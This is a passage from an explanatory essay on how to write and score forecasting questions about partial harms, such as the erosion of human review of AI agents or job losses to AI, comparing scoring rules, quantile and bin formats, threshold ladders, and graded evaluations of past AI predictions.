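To see how this rule treats near misses, suppose B replaces each exact value with a band 0.1 wide, spreading the 50% evenly over 0.05–0.15, the 30% over 0.35–0.45 and the 20% over 0.85–0.95.

| Outcome | Height of B's curve, with the floor | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.46 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.209 |

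An outcome of 0.46 misses B's middle band by 0.01, and the log score penalizes this as much as a miss of 0.15. The log score depends only on the forecast's density at the outcome, so probability placed just next to the outcome doesn't improve it. The CRPS worsens gradually as the outcome moves away from the band.

The log score and CRPS can also rank forecasters in opposite orders. If the outcome is 0.40, A's narrow spike gets the worst possible log score and B gets 1.10, but A has the better CRPS.

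Neither ranking is wrong. The log score penalizes A for claiming that 0.40 was impossible, while the CRPS rewards A for being close. Being close seems more important for most decisions about a gradual harm, since an official who prepared for 0.35 will cope with 0.40. The contrast is often milder in practice than in the table, because a smooth curve gives some probability to values on both sides of its peak. Forecasters judged by the log score should also widen their curves to allow for measurement error, which was about 0.02 in the audit of 2,000 actions.

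The floor puts about 0.5% of the probability on the top half of the scale, where the rare, severe outcomes are, whatever the forecaster draws. Someone who thinks the chance of erosion beyond 0.5 is 0.1% and someone who thinks it is 0.4%, spread evenly, will both do best by drawing nothing there, so a reader can't tell their forecasts apart.

### Bins that have an order

The usual Brier score for several categories adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, one for each category. If the outcome lands in the middle of the three bins, B's 50%, 30% and 20% get

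(0.5 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.78

on a scale from 0 to 2. The formula would be the same if the bins were three candidates in an election. If the outcome lands in the top bin, a forecaster who was certain of the middle bin gets the same 2 as one who was certain of the bottom bin.

GJ Open decided that this was unfair for questions about quantities, such as oil prices or numbers of refugees, because a forecaster who was off by a rounding error scored no better than one who was off by a factor of ten. It adopted an "ordered categorical scoring rule" that gives credit for near misses.

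The common way to do this, which scoringrules also describes, is to score the cumulative probabilities. B gives 50% to the bottom bin and 80% to the bottom two together. An outcome in the middle bin makes the first statement false and the second true, so B gets

(0.5 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.29.

If the outcome falls in the top bin, the forecaster who was certain of the middle bin now scores 1, and the one who was certain of the bottom bin still scores 2.

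The ordered rule is a rough version of the CRPS with thresholds only at 0.2 and 0.6. It is easy to compute and explain, but the score can jump when the outcome crosses a threshold. As the outcome moves from 0.59 to 0.61, B's ordered score rises from 0.29 to 0.89, while B's CRPS rises only from 0.209 to 0.221.

The rule also gives both edges equal weight, however far apart they are. If the question writer cut the bottom bin into four smaller bins, five edges would count, and four of them would be at or below 0.2. The score would then mostly measure how well forecasters distinguish between mild outcomes. Question writers who care about severe erosion should put more of the edges near the top of the range.

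### Do people answer better in quantiles or in bins?

In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats to learn which identifies good forecasters more reliably. In a series of surveys, 1,147 people recruited online answered versions of six questions about quantities, such as the closing exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble on 31 May 2024. In the probability format they divided 100% among five bins, and in the quantile format they gave values for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

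| Measure | Quantiles | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of a person's accuracy within one form (Cronbach's alpha; 1 is perfect) | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Share of the differences in accuracy in those two surveys that the three surveys in between could explain | 66% | 17% |

Simulated data suggest part of the reason for these large differences. Bin scores bunch together when the outcome is unsurprising, so they reveal little about skill. When the outcome is surprising, only poor forecasters who bet heavily on an extreme bin can get a perfect score, so lucky forecasters can look skilled. If a harm suddenly got much worse, the top of the leaderboard might therefore be filled with people who always pick the extreme bin.

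The greater reliability of quantile answers doesn't establish that a group forecasts more accurately in quantiles than in bins. Some of that reliability may come from separating people who understood the task from people who didn't, because quantile answers can be wrong by any amount, while bin scores have a worst possible value.

Some participants clearly hadn't understood the quantile format. Each quantile must be at least as large as the one before, but some people's numbers went down, and others' rose and then fell, as if they were sketching a bell curve. A website could catch these answers by rejecting a 75% value below the 50% value. Quantiles look like the better choice for a small panel of trained forecasters, but the case for using them with the general public is weaker until someone designs a form that people find easier to fill in.

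Quantiles also need their own scoring rule. A common one penalizes forecasters at different rates depending on whether the outcome is below or above their answer. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.05 per unit of distance if the outcome is below the answer and 0.95 per unit if it is above. Raising the answer slightly therefore adds 0.05 per unit to the penalty when the outcome is below it and subtracts 0.95 per unit when the outcome is above it. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 5% chance of being above the answer, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the 95% quantile they actually believe.

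### AI forecasters and their intervals

AI systems now produce a large share of the forecasts on some platforms, and researchers have started to test how well they forecast ranges. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 AI models 1,000 numeric questions generated from news articles and asked for 90% intervals, which should contain the answer nine times out of ten. The models could search a collection of earlier articles before answering.

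All the models were overconfident. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, gave intervals that contained it 61.5% of the time. Most models' intervals contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000. The models widened their intervals on questions where their estimates were further off, but not by enough.

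The test covers models from before spring 2026, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the gap may have shrunk since. But some questions were easier than real forecasts, such as a sample question about the confirmed death toll, by October 2025, of an airliner crash in June of that year.

Qin and Andriushchenko score each interval with a formula from the 1970s. For a 90% interval from l to u,

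score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

Lower scores are better. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss. B's interval from 0.1 to 0.9 always scores 0.8. If B reported 0.1 to 0.4 to look more precise, the width would fall to 0.3, but a one-in-five chance of missing by 0.5 would add an average of 2 to the score.

The benchmark applies this formula to logarithms so that questions about billions don't outweigh questions about single digits. Logarithms would be a poor choice for the review example. Zero has no logarithm, so the formula couldn't score an outcome of no erosion, and a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 would count as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8.

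A forecasting agent can do well on multiple-choice questions and still give poor numeric ranges. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, tested five ways of turning OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol into a forecasting agent. All five agents answered between 69.5% and 72.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers scored numeric forecasts with a relative measure that combines several intervals, where lower is better. Four agents scored between 0.87 and 0.92, and the fifth scored 4.15, which a few very bad intervals could explain.

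ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most of its clients need probabilities over several outcomes or a continuous range. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that it would add quantile questions to the benchmark in the autumn, but there was no public sign of them by early October. Metaculus already had numeric questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, according to *FutureEval spring results*.

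### Choosing the range

A numeric question usually has a lowest and a highest value, but the outcome can fall outside that range. This can't happen with the full scale in the review example, because people can't review less than 0% or more than 100% of actions. But if the question writer measures only new erosion from a starting level of 80% reviewed, and companies raise review to 90%, the degree is (90 − 80)/(0 − 80) = −0.125.

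Under the early rules that Metaculus described, the part of the curve that extended past the edge of the range gave the probability of an outcome beyond it, and all such outcomes earned the same points. For example, on a question about when supersonic passenger flight would return, any date after 2030 was scored the same as no return at all.

For harms without a natural maximum, such as financial losses, an upper limit on the range can discard the most important information. If the range stops at $1 billion, a loss of $1.1 billion and one of $300 billion get the same score, so the top of the range acts as a binary threshold. If the range extends to $500 billion, a cap of 35 on the curve's height prevents forecasters from concentrating their forecast on a band narrower than about $14 billion, which is too wide to distinguish between ordinary losses. A logarithmic scale helps with both problems,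 provided the question handles zero separately.

The range can also reveal what the question writer expects. The bins for the rouble question in the study by Zhu and colleagues were below 80, 80–85, 85–90, 90–95, and 95 or more. Someone who had never looked up the exchange rate could guess from these that it was near 87.

Bins may influence the answers even when forecasters aren't looking for hints. A person with no idea how far human review will erode might assign each of three bins a one-third probability. If the bin edges are 0.2 and 0.6, that answer implies a 67% chance that erosion will exceed 0.2, but if the edges are 0.6 and 0.8, it implies a 67% chance that erosion will exceed 0.6. Quantile questions avoid this problem because they don't show forecasters any values.

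When a platform scores forecasters against a flat curve, as Metaculus does for its Baseline score, the scores depend on the width of the question's range. Doubling the width halves the height of the flat curve, so a forecaster with the same knowledge gains ln(2) = 0.69 in log score. Baseline scores are therefore inflated on questions with overly wide ranges.

### When the data change or stop

Official figures often change after publication. GJ Open resolves a question on the first published figure and ignores later revisions, unless the question specifies otherwise. ForecastBench (2025) resolves its questions about regularly published data against the figures as they are updated and revised. GJ Open's rule gives forecasters a quick and final answer, but they also have to predict any errors in the first figure. Using revised figures is more accurate, but scores may change later.

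The choice matters less under the CRPS than under the density score. If the auditors revise 0.40 to 0.46, no forecaster's CRPS can change by more than 0.06, the size of the revision. With the three bands, the same revision would lower B's log score from 1.10 to −4.61.

Missing data are also easier to handle. In the audit with 400 lost records, the degree was between 0.375 and 0.575, so B's CRPS must be between 0.095 and 0.20. The platform could average the CRPS over the possible degrees, weighting each by the probability the auditors give it.

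The measure may stop altogether, for example because the auditors lose their funding after finding a degree of 0.3 in September 2028. For questions about a minimum, maximum or total over a period, GJ Open uses the latest data available on the closing date. If a question depends on a particular report, it stays open until the report appears. Neither rule works well for an audit that nobody will repeat. The September figure might be a fair substitute if the auditors ran out of money, since three months is a short time for a slow harm. But companies may stop paying for audits because they expect a bad result, in which case the last figure is probably too low.

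A question writer can specify in advance a backup source, the date on which it takes over, and what happens if it also fails. Annulment is a reasonable last resort here, but forecasters should also give a probability that the audits will stop, since that would itself be a bad sign for human oversight.

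## Do graded formats capture partial harm better than thresholds?

Graded formats usually give readers more information about a partial harm than a single threshold does, but a fractional question can hide a disagreement that a threshold would reveal. Which format works better depends on how the damage grows as the harm gets worse.

### The same two forecasters in every format

Forecaster A is certain that human review will erode to degree 0.35. Forecaster B gives a 50% chance to 0.1, a 30% chance to 0.4 and a 20% chance to 0.9. Suppose that damage grows as the cube of the degree, with complete loss of review counting as 1. This could happen if companies stop reviewing the least risky actions first. A then expects damage of 0.35³ = 0.043, and B expects

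(0.5 × 0.1³) + (0.3 × 0.4³) + (0.2 × 0.9³) = 0.166.

B expects almost four times as much damage as A, although both have the same expected degree. About 88% of B's expected damage comes from the outcome B considers least likely.

The table shows both forecasters' answers in the main formats. The last two columns give the lowest and highest expected damage a reader could infer from each answer alone.

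| Format | A's answer | B's answer | Damage A might expect | Damage B might expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.3 | 100% | 50% | 0.027 to 1 | 0.014 to 0.51 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 0 to 0.125 | 0.025 to 0.30 |
| Fractional resolution | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.043 to 0.35 | 0.043 to 0.35 |
| Thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 20%, 20% | 0.008 to 0.064 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
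| Numeric range | All on 0.35 | 50% on 0.1, 30% on 0.4, 20% on 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.166 |

For example, B's 20% at the threshold of 0.5 could mean a 20% chance of exactly 0.5 and an 80% chance of no erosion, which gives 0.025. It could also mean a 20% chance of complete loss and an 80% chance of just under 0.5, which gives 0.30.

Fractional resolution does badly here because an expected degree of 0.35 is compatible with both A's certainty and a 35% chance that review disappears completely. Either single threshold shows that A and B disagree, but not who is more worried. With four thresholds, the least expected damage consistent with B's forecasts exceeds the most consistent with A's, so a reader can tell that B is more worried without seeing either full distribution.

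Probabilistic resolution gives the same answers as the threshold it is attached to, as long as forecasters expect the resolver to judge well. It helps when auditors have lost the records needed to tell whether the threshold was crossed, but it doesn't capture partial harm when erosion stops at 0.49, just below the threshold.

Other damage curves would change the ranking of the formats. If damage is proportional to the degree, a reader needs only the 0.35 that both forecasters give. If erosion does no damage below 0.5 and complete damage at 0.5 or above, the threshold question gives the expected damage exactly, 0 for A and 0.2 for B. A numeric range works for every curve, which is its main advantage when readers disagree about the damage.

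### Binary forecasts and real losses

Taleb and Tetlock's *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) draws a similar distinction between yes-or-no predictions ("binaries") and exposures whose size can vary ("vanilla"). It argues that most real exposures are vanilla and that binaries capture them poorly. An extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* uses the First World War as an example. A few observers early in the 20th century saw that the great powers might go to war, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people. Someone who had correctly predicted the war would still have been unprepared for its scale.

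Multiplying the probability p of reaching a cutoff K by the damage at K gives the expected damage from such outcomes only if the damage stays the same above K. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, works out the size of the error when it doesn't. In B's case, this estimate would be 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.025, but the outcome of 0.9 contributes 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.146, almost six times as much.

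The error can be larger for harms with no natural maximum, such as financial losses. Under a power law, the chance of a loss above K is proportional to K^−α, and the average loss among those above K is α/(α − 1) times K. With α = 1.15, which Taleb uses in one illustration, that average is 7.7 times K. Suppose forecasters give a 2% chance of an AI accident costing at least $1 billion. A reader might multiply the two numbers and get $20 million, but with the same α the expected loss from such accidents is about $153 million. Under a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal curve, the error shrinks toward zero as the cutoff rises.

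Taleb concludes that, under power laws, "collapse" and "disaster" shouldn't be treated as yes-or-no events, since disasters have no typical size. He compares a yes-or-no question about them to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. He also says that a finite number of yes-or-no bets can't replicate a loss with no upper limit. This is less of a problem for the review example, whose scale ends at 1, but the damage done by unreviewed agents has no obvious limit.

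The argument is most persuasive where a reader would multiply a probability by a loss, and weaker as a case against yes-or-no questions in general. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answer later criticism from Taleb and others by noting that their forecasting tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon. Across more than 400 questions over four years, their teams' average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group and other competitors. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers agree that estimating the risk of a war that kills millions requires continuous distributions and a scoring rule that heavily penalizes missing a rare event.

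They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their methods work on such risks. The tournament questions covered events that question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance. Asking forecasters for a full distribution doesn't make them good at judging its far end, so B's 20% estimate for near-total erosion may be badly wrong even though the format lets B report it.

### How much information a cutoff loses

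A cutoff also wastes data. Suppose auditors measure the degree of erosion at 100 companies to estimate the average. The degrees are normally distributed, with a true average of 0.35 and a known standard deviation σ of 0.1. If the auditors publish every measurement, the estimate has a standard error of σ/√100 = 0.01.

Now suppose they publish only whether each company reached a cutoff. Let p be the share of companies that do, n the number of companies, and φ the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff. The observed share varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Moving the true average by a small amount d changes the expected share by about φd/σ. The standard error of the estimated average is therefore

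σ√(p(1 − p)/n)/φ,

and the information that remains, compared with exact measurements, is

φ²/(p(1 − p)).

With the cutoff at 0.35, p is 0.5 and φ is 0.399, so 64% of the information remains. The loss grows quickly as the cutoff moves away from the average.

| What the auditors publish for each company | Information kept | Companies needed to match 100 exact measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The exact degree | 100% | 100 |
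| Whether it reached 0.35 | 64% | 157 |
| Whether it reached 0.5 | 27% | about 370 |
| Whether it reached 0.6 | 5% | about 2,000 |
| Which of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 it reached | 84% | 119 |
| Which of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 it reached | 92% | 108 |

Three well-placed thresholds recover more than half of what the best single cutoff loses. Nine evenly spaced ones recover more than three-quarters, and they don't require the question writer to guess the average in advance. With a single cutoff, a bad guess makes the loss much larger, and question writers who care about severe harm will tend to choose a high cutoff that few companies reach.

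These figures depend on the assumptions. If the auditors didn't know the spread in advance, they couldn't estimate the average from one cutoff, because a low average with a wide spread can put as many companies above 0.5 as a higher average with a narrow spread. But if every company either kept nearly all of its review or dropped nearly all of it, a cutoff at 0.5 would lose almost no information. The format should therefore depend partly on whether the harm is likely to leave companies in the middle of the scale.

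A ladder of thresholds is also simple to run on a platform that accepts only yes-or-no questions, because the writer can ask one question per level. Unlike a single threshold, it also allows a check for consistency. Erosion can't reach 0.6 without reaching 0.4, so the probability for 0.6 can't be higher than the probability for 0.4. If forecasters give 20% for 0.4 and 25% for 0.6, at least one forecast is wrong.

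### A ladder for lost jobs

Manifold has something close to a ladder for the partial replacement of workers. *In what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?* has companion markets for 50% and 90%, and traders bet on the decade in which each level will first be reached. The 25% level is reached when either U-6, a broader US unemployment rate that includes people who want work but have stopped looking, reaches 25%, or the share of people in the labor force falls by 25% from its 2024 value of 62.5%, to about 46.9%. The other markets use the same rules at 50% and 90%.

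| Share of jobs in the title | Price for 2030–2039 | Price for 2030–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29% | 54% |
| 50% | 22% | 44% |
| 90% | 18% | 47% |

The last column seems to break the rule for ladders, because 90% can't be gone by 2049 unless 50% is too. This might be noise, since the prices come from copies made at different dates and only a handful of people had traded. Another possible explanation is that the options run from 2030 to 2099, with none for "never". A commenter expects the 25% market to be annulled if that level is reached before 2030. If Manifold would also annul a market whose level is never reached, each price is an estimate of when the level will be reached, assuming it is reached this century.

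The prices could then be consistent. Suppose traders see a 60% chance of 50% job losses this century and a 20% chance of 90% job losses. The chances of reaching those levels by 2049 would be 0.60 × 0.44 = 26% and 0.20 × 0.47 = 9%. A reader can't recover those figures from the published prices, so the ladder provides little information about how many jobs traders expect to disappear. Adding "never" as an option would fix most of this problem.

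The measure can miss job losses. A commenter on Manifold's *Will AI take 50% of human jobs before 2045?* objects that people who lose work to AI may leave the workforce, so unemployment vastly understates the jobs taken. The participation rule accounts for some of these people, but the market doesn't add the two measures together. Suppose U-6 rises from 8% to 20% while participation falls from 62.5% to 50%. If everyone counted in U-6 is out of work, the share of adults with jobs falls from 57.5% to 40%. That is a relative drop of 30%, but the 25% market still doesn't resolve for that year.

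Neither rule requires AI to be the cause, so a severe economic depression could lead to a yes resolution. The markets also explicitly exclude hours worked, so they would record no loss if everyone's week fell from 40 hours to 20.

Numeric questions can pick up some of these changes. Forecasters for Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect the average working week to fall from 38 hours to 34, according to *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. If 10% of workers also lost their jobs, total hours would fall by about 19%, but no level on Manifold's ladder would detect the drop. Even a question about hours may miss part of the change, because the forecasters also expect a rise in "dark leisure", when people are at work but doing less.

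### When a threshold is the better question

Some harms involve a step that is hard to undo. If a legislature abolishes the right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, a yes-or-no question about the vote captures the event better than a scale from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no question would also be better for a tipping point in human review if its location were known.

Fractional resolution works well when forecasters know almost nothing about where the tipping point is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that erosion of degree x has passed it is x. The expected degree then equals the chance of passing the tipping point, so 0.35 is the right figure for both A and B. But if the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, A's chance of passing it is 0 and B's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because an outcome of 0.9 passes 80% of the possible locations.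 A numeric range lets readers recalculate the chance when they learn more about where the tipping point is.

Thresholds also suit rules that trigger action. If a law suspends new agents once audited review falls below half, companies need to know how likely that is, and B's expected degree of 0.35 doesn't give them that probability. They can get it, 20%, from B's numeric forecast, but a direct question is quicker and may lead forecasters to think harder about the legal cutoff. The rule also gives companies a reason to keep their figures at or just above half.

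Tetlock and colleagues argue that choosing when to sound an alarm is a value judgment for policymakers, and that forecasters should concentrate on accuracy. In their hypothetical curves, based roughly on tournament results, a superforecaster who catches 84% of real threats would also raise the alarm in 50% of the cases where there was no threat, and an ordinary forecaster in 67%. To catch 99%, the false alarm rates would be 90% and 96%. Better forecasting reduces false alarms for the same share of threats caught, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for a real warning. A question writer who sets the only cutoff at 0.5 makes part of that decision for everyone who uses the forecast.

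Resolvers may agree more easily on a yes or no than on a degree, at least when the degree is far from the threshold. Suppose two resolvers each estimate the degree of harm with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Their estimates will differ by 0.11 on average. With a threshold of 0.5, they will give the same verdict almost every time if the true degree is 0.1, about 88% of the time if it is 0.35, and half the time if it is 0.5. At 0.5, a tiny difference between their estimates can lead to opposite verdicts, whereas their fractional answers would differ only slightly.

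A yes or no is also easy to record publicly, and few people will misread it years later. But precise-looking cutoffs aren't always clear. One copy of Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?* lists 46.9% as the participation level after a 50% fall, but that is the level after a 25% fall. Another copy has the correct figure of 31.3%, but its creator annulled the market because the phrasing could confuse people.

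### Grading the pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how AI might progress from 2025 through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They graded quantities by pace, so a grade of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall grade was about 0.65.

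Grading a forecast by the pace of change preserves differences that a yes-or-no grade would erase. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June, and it reached that figure by October. A question with a June deadline would have resolved no, the same result as if the company had gone bankrupt. Measured by the time taken, the valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at around $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

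The overall grade depends on how the authors average the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean grade of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power. The authors prefer to average by category so that one topic doesn't dominate, which is sensible.

The choice of which prediction to compare with the outcome can matter just as much. AI Futures Project published a graph predicting how long a coding task AI systems would be able to complete, but the graph contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed and 1.04 times as fast as the group's model should have predicted. An evaluator would use 0.66 to hold the forecasters to what they published and 1.04 to test their model.

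In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the overall figure from 65% to roughly 70–90%. The new figure excludes older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase doesn't establish that reality was catching up with the scenario. The update also uses a lower estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began, which reduced the grade for that category. It raises the possibility that the biggest miss, on a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, came from choosing the wrong measure. That may be right, but a resolver who can replace a measure after seeing the result has a lot of freedom over the grade.

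Seemingly small changes in pace affect the forecast. According to the update, AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

A pace also works only for quantities that change gradually. The scenario had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the authors say apparently hasn't happened. Saying it happened at 75% speed makes little sense. A reader who commented on the first grading raised a related problem, which is that claims that an AI system is aligned can't be graded until something goes wrong. The 65% therefore describes the parts of the scenario that were easiest to measure, which may not be the ones that matter most for human control.

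### Grading Kurzweil on five levels

In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated as "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". Only 59% of the ratings were either "true" or "false", so a yes-or-no format would have forced the other 41% to one side.

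The nine assessors rated 42% of the statements as true and 46% as false, combining the two levels of true and the two levels of false. A second group of volunteers, from the site Youtopia, rated 30% as true and 57% as false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct in one version of his tally. This gap is a good reason not to let forecasters grade themselves, though Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves much less favorably than Kurzweil did.

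Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, with 34 assessors making 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Scoring these levels as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 gives an average of 0.30. On a scale of 1 to 5, the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement averaged 0.97. Complete agreement would give 0, and an even spread over the five levels would give 1.4.

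The assessors agreed only moderately. They were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. They disagreed most about the claim that computing would be so widespread that students would rarely have trouble for lack of a computer, perhaps because they differed over what "rarely" meant.

A standard deviation of 0.97 becomes 0.24 when the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each statement got about 29 ratings, so the standard error of its average would be only about 0.045 if the assessors' errors were independent. But the gap between the two groups in the 2009 exercise suggests that members of a group may share a tendency to be strict or generous, which would make the standard error larger.

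The average also doesn't reflect how hard the predictions were. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed assessors to ignore whether a statement was specific or trivial, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. A forecast of a major pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false, but a forecast of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. A forecaster could therefore raise the average by being vague.

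The score also depends on how Armstrong split the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. One assessor rated the first half false and the second half true, but objected that the second was only trivially true. The two halves average 0.5, even though the prediction was false when taken as a single claim about intelligent roads.

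Neither exercise comes close to the fractional resolution a platform would need. The forecasters hadn't agreed to the scales in advance, and most of the hard decisions came after the outcomes were known. The grades still preserved partial successes that a count of hits and misses would have lost. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for an essay of the same name that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It improves on the method by stating what future evidence would change each verdict.

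### Choosing a format for oversight and for jobs

For the erosion of human oversight, a numeric-range question is the best choice. The damage probably grows faster than the degree of erosion, since companies have good reason to keep people on the riskiest actions longest. If so, the chance of near-total erosion matters more than the average. A platform that can't accept distributions should ask about thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 instead of asking for a single fraction. A would answer 100%, 0% and 0%, and B would answer 50%, 20% and 20%, so readers could see that only B is worried about severe erosion. Steps that are hard to reverse, such as the repeal of a right to human review, should have their own yes-or-no questions, which the resolver can answer with a probability if the evidence is incomplete.

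Fractional resolution suits job displacement better, at least while losses are modest. One claims clerk's lost job does roughly as much damage as another's, so total damage is roughly proportional to the number of jobs lost. A government budgeting for retraining mostly needs the expected number. A question could resolve to the fraction by which total hours worked in an occupation have fallen since it opened. This would count both layoffs and shorter weeks, but the rules would have to deal with declines that AI didn't cause. For the whole economy, a numeric range is worth the extra effort again, because losing half of all jobs could do far more than twice the damage of losing a quarter, especially to a state that depends on taxing wages.
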